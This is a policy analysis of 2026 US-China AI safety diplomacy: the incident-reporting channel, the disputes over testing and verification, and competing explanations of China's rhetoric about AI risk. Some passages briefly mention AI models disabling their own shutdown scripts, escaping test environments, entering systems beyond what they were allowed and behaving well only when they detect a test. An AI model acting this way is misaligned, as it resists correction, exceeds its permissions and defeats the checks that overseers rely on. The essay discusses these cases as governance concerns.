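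ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese versions together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Neither version requires the governments to discuss machines far more intelligent than people, though "super intelligence" might lead an American reader to think they had agreed to do so.

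### What Chinese negotiators wanted next

Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua, found China's position vague, as Americans did. Before the summit, she complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that Beijing had published no clear agenda, which let Washington shape most of the discussion.

A fuller account of what China wanted appeared in early October in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, and it cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. They hoped to make progress on three subjects in November:

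- **Grading risks.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to do so.
- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

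Agreed definitions of which AI incidents to report, and consequences for failing to report them, would be real progress. If an AI agent copied itself to a server outside its laboratory and engineers deleted the copy an hour later, one government might see a dangerous escape and the other a minor software fault. Agreed definitions would settle in advance whether to report it. Consequences for staying silent would give both governments a reason to use the channel.

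However, these aims come from unnamed people through a state-linked account, not from a published Chinese proposal, so Beijing could deny them without consequence. On October 8, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and the ministry referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

### Has the dialogue met since September?

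Neither government seems to have reported a meeting of the dialogue since New York. On November 17, the day before leaders gathered in Shenzhen for an Asia-Pacific summit, the next meeting still had no separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due in November in the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

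In a speech that month, Bessent described work that was under way, including a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, but he did not announce a completed session. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported on November 11 that the United States and China were starting a new round of AI talks. The officials may have met without announcing it, but neither side has published any results.

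### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, in which Xi calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the article comes from a news aggregator and does not describe them.

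The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's summary of the meeting does not mention this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one, people must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" may begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own targets after a general ordered an attack would break the first rule but not the second.

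Xi may well have agreed to some version of this. Chinese officials have called for human control of weapons since at least 2023, so agreeing would not have been a concession. But without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken the agreement.

### Why China distrusts American safety talk

Many Chinese analysts suspect that the United States raises AI safety to hold China back. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, describes a common version of the argument, which holds that the United States seeks rules to constrain others when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is large. Some Chinese experts also ask why a country without a general federal AI law should lead a discussion of safety.

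American policy has given them examples to cite. Fudan University notes that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to tighten allied controls on chipmaking equipment around the time of the May summit. During the summit, Anthropic warned in a report that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to close most of the gap with the United States. Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

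Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was winning the AI race, according to Asia Times. In May, Bessent had said that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". A Chinese official could conclude from either explanation that Washington cared more about its position in the race than about the danger from AI.

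That suspicion is reasonable even if the Americans are sincere. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, as a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 reportedly found, and both countries agree to spend three extra months testing each new model. The public would be safer, but the American lead would remain eight months. If only the United States slowed down, China would catch up. A safety rule that treats the two countries equally can still favour the one that is ahead, which makes it harder for the other to tell concern from self-interest.

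On June 1, the *People's Daily* published a commentary on cooperation with the United States. It began warmly, but Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) stresses that the offer was conditional. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had set out her own terms in May. She wanted exchanges to be reciprocal, focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and include the Global South. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange.

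Chinese analysts also worry that a deal between only two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry reaffirmed the UN's central role three days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, but also said it was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue. Analysts worry too that Congress or a later president might abandon an agreement after China had made concessions. According to Geopolitechs, some fear that after a political change in Washington, the arrangements China had accepted could even be used as evidence that it was "non-transparent" or "non-compliant".

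### Why Americans distrust China

American sceptics point to the talks in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation criticized restrictions on China's AI industry and made little progress on safety. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (McGuire), he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, which he believes would change Beijing's calculations.

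More pressure might give China a reason to bargain, but it would also confirm the belief that safety talks and chip controls are part of the same strategy. McGuire's proposal could therefore produce the behaviour he expects. His critics have to explain why China would offer more if Washington relaxed its controls first. The talks so far have not tested whether it would.

Other critics, cited in ChinaFile, doubt China's reliability in general and accuse it of a long history of dissembling in arms control and in communication between the two militaries. This matters for an incident channel, which is useful only if someone answers it quickly and tells the truth. American officials also suspect that Chinese companies have copied abilities from leading American models by training on their answers, a practice called *distillation*. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese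 AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

Some former American officials support dialogue partly because it could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument is a sensible way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but in Beijing it will sound like an admission that the talks are a way to gather intelligence.

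The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts that scepticism is appropriate but still supports talks, because people can misuse a model anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Neither government needs to trust the other to want a warning that an AI agent has escaped.

### Incident reporting, testing and verification

China has gone furthest on incident reporting, where it has agreed in writing to a channel. The governments have not said who will staff it, what they must report or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, fears that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

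A recent case shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the model was American and the system Australian, it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident, although China would have good reason to want to know.

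The Chinese government would also need to learn about incidents in China before it could report them. A company could follow TC260's voluntary emergency guidelines without telling the government that a model had escaped.

China has made no public offer on testing. Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's summary of the agreed dialogue did not list that subject. Xiao proposes a joint technical group that would compare testing methods and work towards common expectations for tests before release. The two countries could do this without opening their laboratories to each other. For example, each could run the same shutdown test on its own models, and they could then discuss how well the test worked. The results would still depend on each side's honesty.

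Verification is the hardest part. In a *black-box* test, outsiders send questions to a model and study its answers. In a *white-box* inspection, they also examine its weights, code or training data. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts are likely to see deep white-box inspection as a red line, because foreign testers could use it to gather intelligence about Chinese companies and perhaps sensitive government data. Black-box tests reveal less, and a model could pass one by behaving well only when it detects that it is being tested.

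This objection is weaker for China's open-weight models, because anyone can already examine their published weights and letting American testers do the same would reveal nothing new. It is much stronger for training data and unreleased models, but inspectors would have to examine these to catch a dangerous system before its release.

Cai's demand for reciprocity is compatible with inspections that both countries design and accept, but she was not speaking for the government. The United States does not appear to have offered Chinese inspectors access to American laboratories.

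On December 8, 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a pause in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would support one if it were global and verifiable and included China. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected the idea, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). She called for timely improvements to measures against loss of control over AI and for more discussion of AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums, but did not mention verification.

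## Concern or positioning: the rival explanations tested

Chinese officials responded to the dangers of AI in three ways over two days in September 2026. On Sunday the 13th, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that put threats to political stability first. On Monday, TC260 released version 3.0 of the Safety Framework, which includes cases of models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered American calls to slow AI down by criticizing "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

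Analysts have offered four main explanations for China's language about AI: positioning against the United States, real fear of a catastrophe, concern for the Party's own control, and the need for a country near the frontier to say such things if it wants to lead. One government could have all four motives, but each would lead it to act differently, so its conduct can be evidence for or against each.

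### Positioning against the United States

On the positioning view, Chinese officials talk about humanity and AI risk mainly to weaken American dominance and win users for Chinese technology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China comes close to this view when writing about WAICO and open models. In DigiChina, she calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology. But she doesn't dismiss the safety talk, and she expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

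Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations accepts that the United States and China will eventually have to cooperate against dangers such as AI-designed bioweapons. But he thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

The timing of the Action Plan is only weak evidence for positioning. China published it three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan on July 23, 2025. The American plan opened with a race for "global dominance", while the Action Plan called for "global solidarity". But the World AI Conference takes place in Shanghai every year, so Chinese officials had a reason to publish that week whatever Washington did. They are also unlikely to have written a 13-point plan in three days, though they may have had time to adjust its tone.

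Samm Sacks of New America heard a Chinese participant in Shanghai complain that the first line of the American plan made life very hard for those in China who wanted safety guardrails, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If that complaint is typical, American talk of dominance weakens the Chinese officials and scientists whose concern about AI is most likely to be real.

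Market interest is better evidence of positioning than timing is. In *China's AI Strategy*, the academic Di Dongsheng urges China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Alicia García Herrero writes in CEIAS's collection that cheap open models can take market share from American companies and force down their prices. China's government praises openness, offers training and attacks export controls, as a government with these aims would.

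Market interest explains the warnings themselves less well. A regulator does not help its country's companies sell models by publishing a list of ways models deceive their testers, though foreign customers may like to hear that a supplier cares about safety.

TC260 tells Chinese companies far more about loss of control than Chinese diplomats tell the UN. If positioning were the main motive, one would expect officials to give their gravest warnings to foreigners. One might also expect them to offer safety measures in exchange for chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) warns Washington against that trade and recommends walking away if it is all that Chinese officials want. He argues that half-hearted safety work, done as a concession, would not make the models safe.

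No such offer seems to be public. The closest thing is a request Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai, where several people wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its entity list, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Those people described the removal as an easy gesture of goodwill, which is different from making it a condition for action on safety.

A sceptic could object that the positioning explanation fits any behaviour. Its supporters could explain an official's warning about losing control of AI as an attempt to look responsible, and his silence as an attempt to protect Chinese companies. They can answer this objection only by making a prediction that might turn out wrong. The best candidate is a prediction about a pause in AI development, tested more fully below.

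### Real fear of a catastrophe

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks China takes the risk seriously. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong likewise thinks both sides are concerned that the AI race could lead to an "out of control" scenario, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist concludes that Chinese officials already accept that the risks are serious but still need persuading that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. The increase is good evidence of concern among researchers but weaker evidence that Xi shares it. It may also reflect a rise in Chinese papers on every kind of AI.

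MIRI's memo of Chinese statements is the best-known collection of evidence for this explanation. Of its thirteen entries, the first eight quote leaders, official documents or declarations that China joined, and the last five are about CnAISDA and individual scholars. Every mention of extinction or "existential" risk is in those last five, so someone reading the list quickly could mistake the scientists' fears for the government's.

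By its last update on October 13, 2026, MIRI's memo had added TC260's September 14 warning about self-improving AI, but not the foreign ministry's "fear-mongering" remark from the same day. A hostile compiler could produce the opposite memo, also with genuine quotations, from passages that MIRI left out of the same speeches.

A selection like MIRI's can refute the claim that Chinese officials never talk about losing control of AI, since one example is enough. It cannot show how often they talk about it or how much it matters to them. Measuring how often would require fixing the sample before reading it, for instance by taking every public speech Xi has given on AI since 2023, and then counting how many raise the subject and at what length. Even a perfect count would cover only what officials say, which may not reflect how much the subject matters to them.

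A frightened government should also bind its own laboratories and look for limits that others would accept. China's measures of this kind are mostly voluntary, and its government is pushing for rapid adoption of AI across the economy. Under the "AI+" initiative, the State Council wants the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

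This objection is weaker than it looks, because spreading the use of AI is different from racing to build the most powerful system. A minister could want AI in every factory and still fear a model that rewrites itself. Transformer points out that the AI+ plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

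Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. If the government were very afraid of such systems, it would probably have more to say to him.

The fear could also be real without being urgent. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies are debating. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". People who share Xu's view could support careful research on shutdown tests and still see no reason to delay anything this year.

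### Control in the Party's own sense

Rebecca Arcesati suspects that the Party is leaning towards a broad idea of human control that covers people's judgment and power as well as the behaviour of machines. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, goes further and questions whose control Xi means when he asks for "human control" over AI. Lee argues that Americans are debating safety against speed, while the main debate in China is about control against speed, where control means the Party's command of information, data and social order.

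Chen's essay is the best evidence for this explanation. He named six kinds of risk, beginning with political security. He wrote that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that one convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. The translator David Cowhig explains in his summary, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, that the ministry sees a threat to the Party's hold on power once anyone can cheaply produce persuasive, human-sounding posts on an industrial scale.

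Thorbecke (2026) observes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen put cyber threats second, and he did not propose slowing AI down. He wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology.

But a minister of state security would probably put political security first whatever he thought about runaway AI, because it is his job, so his ranking is weak evidence of the whole government's priorities. Lee answers that some rankings matter more than others, because the Chinese experts who worry about frontier risks have much less institutional power than the security services and the industrial ministries. Lee also says that Chinese developers worry more about breaking content rules than about what a future model might do, because a political mistake can put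 them out of business now.

Lee's employer is not a neutral observer, since Transformer names it among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's belief in an AI race with China. Lee's argument could still be right, and China's rules support it, because they strictly regulate what chatbots tell the public but only lightly regulate what laboratories build.

Version 3.0 of the Safety Framework is harder to explain as a concern about online speech, because it describes a model tampering with its own off switch. Yet the committee that described this behaviour works under the same internet regulator that polices online speech, and Chen's essay appeared in a magazine affiliated with that regulator. Officials there may separate controlling speech from controlling AI less sharply than foreigners do, since the Party would also lose control of a model that escaped human control.

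### Credibility near the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributes the change in tone to China's progress. In DigiChina, she argues that leaders of a country near the frontier must engage with foreign concerns to be credible abroad. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic, and whether action will follow. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, similarly thinks that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international standards.

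This explanation differs from positioning because the fears come from the audience. A company that wants to sell airliners has to talk about crashes, whether or not its directors worry about them, and it need not be targeting a rival. Such talk can also become binding. Now that Xi has publicly promised human control of AI, a foreign buyer can ask him about the Chinese model that escaped from a British test environment.

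The evidence from 2026 fits this explanation. By March the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on the Stanford index that Euronews cites, and four months later Xi spoke of loss of control. He also seems to tailor his message to his audience. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi on September 13, he promoted an "open ecosystem for AI" (quoted in Thorbecke). Eleven days later, at the White House, he talked about human control.

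The evidence from earlier years fits Lu's explanation less well. DeepSeek-R1 made China a credible rival in January 2025, but the Action Plan of that July did not mention loss of control. Zhang Jun had already warned the Security Council about loss of control in 2023, when Chinese models were far behind. A defender of Lu could reply that one admired model did not make China a leader, and that an ambassador's remarks commit the government to little. Both replies are fair, but they make the explanation less precise about when to expect warnings.

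The governments that came to Shanghai in July mostly wanted access to AI, and a cheap model would please them more than a warning about loss of control. Such a warning is more useful with the UN Secretary-General, who asked for common approaches to testing, and with governments that already have safety institutes. China may need credibility with both audiences, which would help to explain why Xi put open-source AI and loss of control into one speech.

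### Would a trailing power ask for a pause?

A country that is behind in AI gains if the leading country slows down. So if Chinese officials used safety language only to weaken the United States, they would probably call for a pause in AI development, or at least applaud when Americans call for one. President Trump reasons this way. According to Lee, he has denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

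Whether the follower gains depends on the kind of slowdown. In the earlier example, America leads by eight months and both countries otherwise progress at the same speed.

| Kind of slowdown | What happens to the eight-month lead | Does China gain ground? |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the Americans wait, for three months** | It shrinks to five months | Yes |
| **Both countries wait for three months** | It stays at eight months | No |
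| **Both stop until further notice** | It stays at eight months while the stop lasts | No |
| **Neither may go beyond today's best American model** | It disappears after eight months | Yes |

A purely self-interested country that was behind in AI would want only the United States to pause, or would propose a limit on AI development that it had not yet reached. It would avoid a pause of equal length for both countries, and a complete stop would be even worse for it if it expected to catch up.

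No Chinese official seems to have publicly asked for any of these. MIRI was looking for signs that China would cooperate, and the only call for a pause in its memo is the 2023 open letter, which the scientist Zeng Yi signed on his own behalf. Zhang Jun's "stop button" was for emergencies. He also said that leading technology companies should avoid technologies that may have serious consequences. This is his closest match to the predicted behaviour, since most of those companies were American in 2023, but he did not name a technology or propose a rule.

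China then got a much better opportunity to encourage an American slowdown. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, senior people at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese media gave this some coverage but Chinese officials made no statement about it. A government that mainly wanted to slow the United States down could have praised the executives with almost no downside.

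The official reaction came only after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry rebuked the essay and the commerce ministry presented it as fresh evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony".

Amodei's essay is an imperfect test, however, because he combined the slowdown with a request for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. He also wrote that America's lead would limit its ability to slow down. On the figures above, American laboratories would have at most eight months for extra safety work, while the chip controls would help lengthen the lead again. A country that is behind has little reason to welcome such an offer. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes,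 complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap.

Sheehan and Zhuang find that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and only lightly about pacing. They describe the wider Chinese technology community as sceptical of pacing, which falls short of rejecting it, and report that some influential people in AI policy have shown interest in it in private conversations. Their account suggests that "fear-mongering" may not be China's final answer.

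But state media soon made the same accusation against Americans who opposed a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to contain China. If people in Beijing see containment both in a slowdown and in its opposite, removing the chip controls from Amodei's plan might not have won them over.

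China trails the United States in AI, and a pause could help it. One reason for China to turn one down is that it could hardly ask the Americans to wait without being asked to wait too, and an equal delay would leave it behind. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

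Chinese laboratories may also depend on continued American progress. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can build on what American laboratories learn about alignment and security. If the American laboratories paused, the Chinese ones would have less to build on, so the three-month American delay in the table would close the gap by less than three months.

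Beijing may have kept quiet for tactical reasons, since public praise would have made a slowdown harder to defend in Washington. American opponents of regulation already accuse campaigners of serving China. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, has claimed that Chinese propagandists are trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, according to Transformer. Official statements could not reveal a covert campaign. But if praise, silence and attack all count as signs of strategy, this explanation cannot be used to predict what China will do.

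The absence of a call for a pause therefore counts against the crudest form of positioning, in which officials say whatever would slow the United States down. It is still consistent with a subtler form, because if Beijing expects to gain by spreading its own models around the world, it has little wish for anyone to stop. It also counts against overwhelming fear as an explanation, since a government that thought a catastrophe was near would probably have named the terms on which it would join a slowdown, even while rejecting Amodei's.

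Both governments rejected a slowdown before the September summit (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026), and Trump wrote that the only guardrail his country needed was a strong and smart president. If relative position explained their stances, the country ahead would resist a pause and the country behind would want one. Since both resisted, each probably cared more about what it would lose by slowing its own AI than about what its rival would lose.

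### Predictions and findings

The table sets what each explanation would lead one to expect beside what China has done up to December 2026.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Positioning** | Safety language comes with attacks on chip controls and offers to developing countries | Yes, in most of the main international texts |
| **Positioning** | Officials warn foreigners more strongly than they warn Chinese companies | No; the domestic Safety Framework is the more detailed |
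| **Positioning** | Officials call for a slowdown that would cost the United States more | No public call, and open hostility to Amodei's proposal |
| **Fear of catastrophe** | Officials describe concretely how people could lose control of AI | Yes at TC260; Xi and the diplomats stay general |
| **Fear of catastrophe** | Binding rules cover dangerous models before release | Barely; registration of open models could become such a rule |
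| **Fear of catastrophe** | China proposes limits that would bind itself and its rivals | No, though it has agreed to a channel for AI incidents |
| **The Party's own control** | Rules on content are stricter than rules on frontier research | Yes |
| **The Party's own control** | Officials take little interest in models that resist shutdown | No; version 3.0 describes them at length |
| **Credibility** | Warnings become more prominent as Chinese models approach the frontier | Partly; Xi's 2026 speech fits, but the 2023 warning and the 2025 Action Plan do not |
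| **Credibility** | Public promises run ahead of binding commitments | Yes so far, which positioning would also predict |
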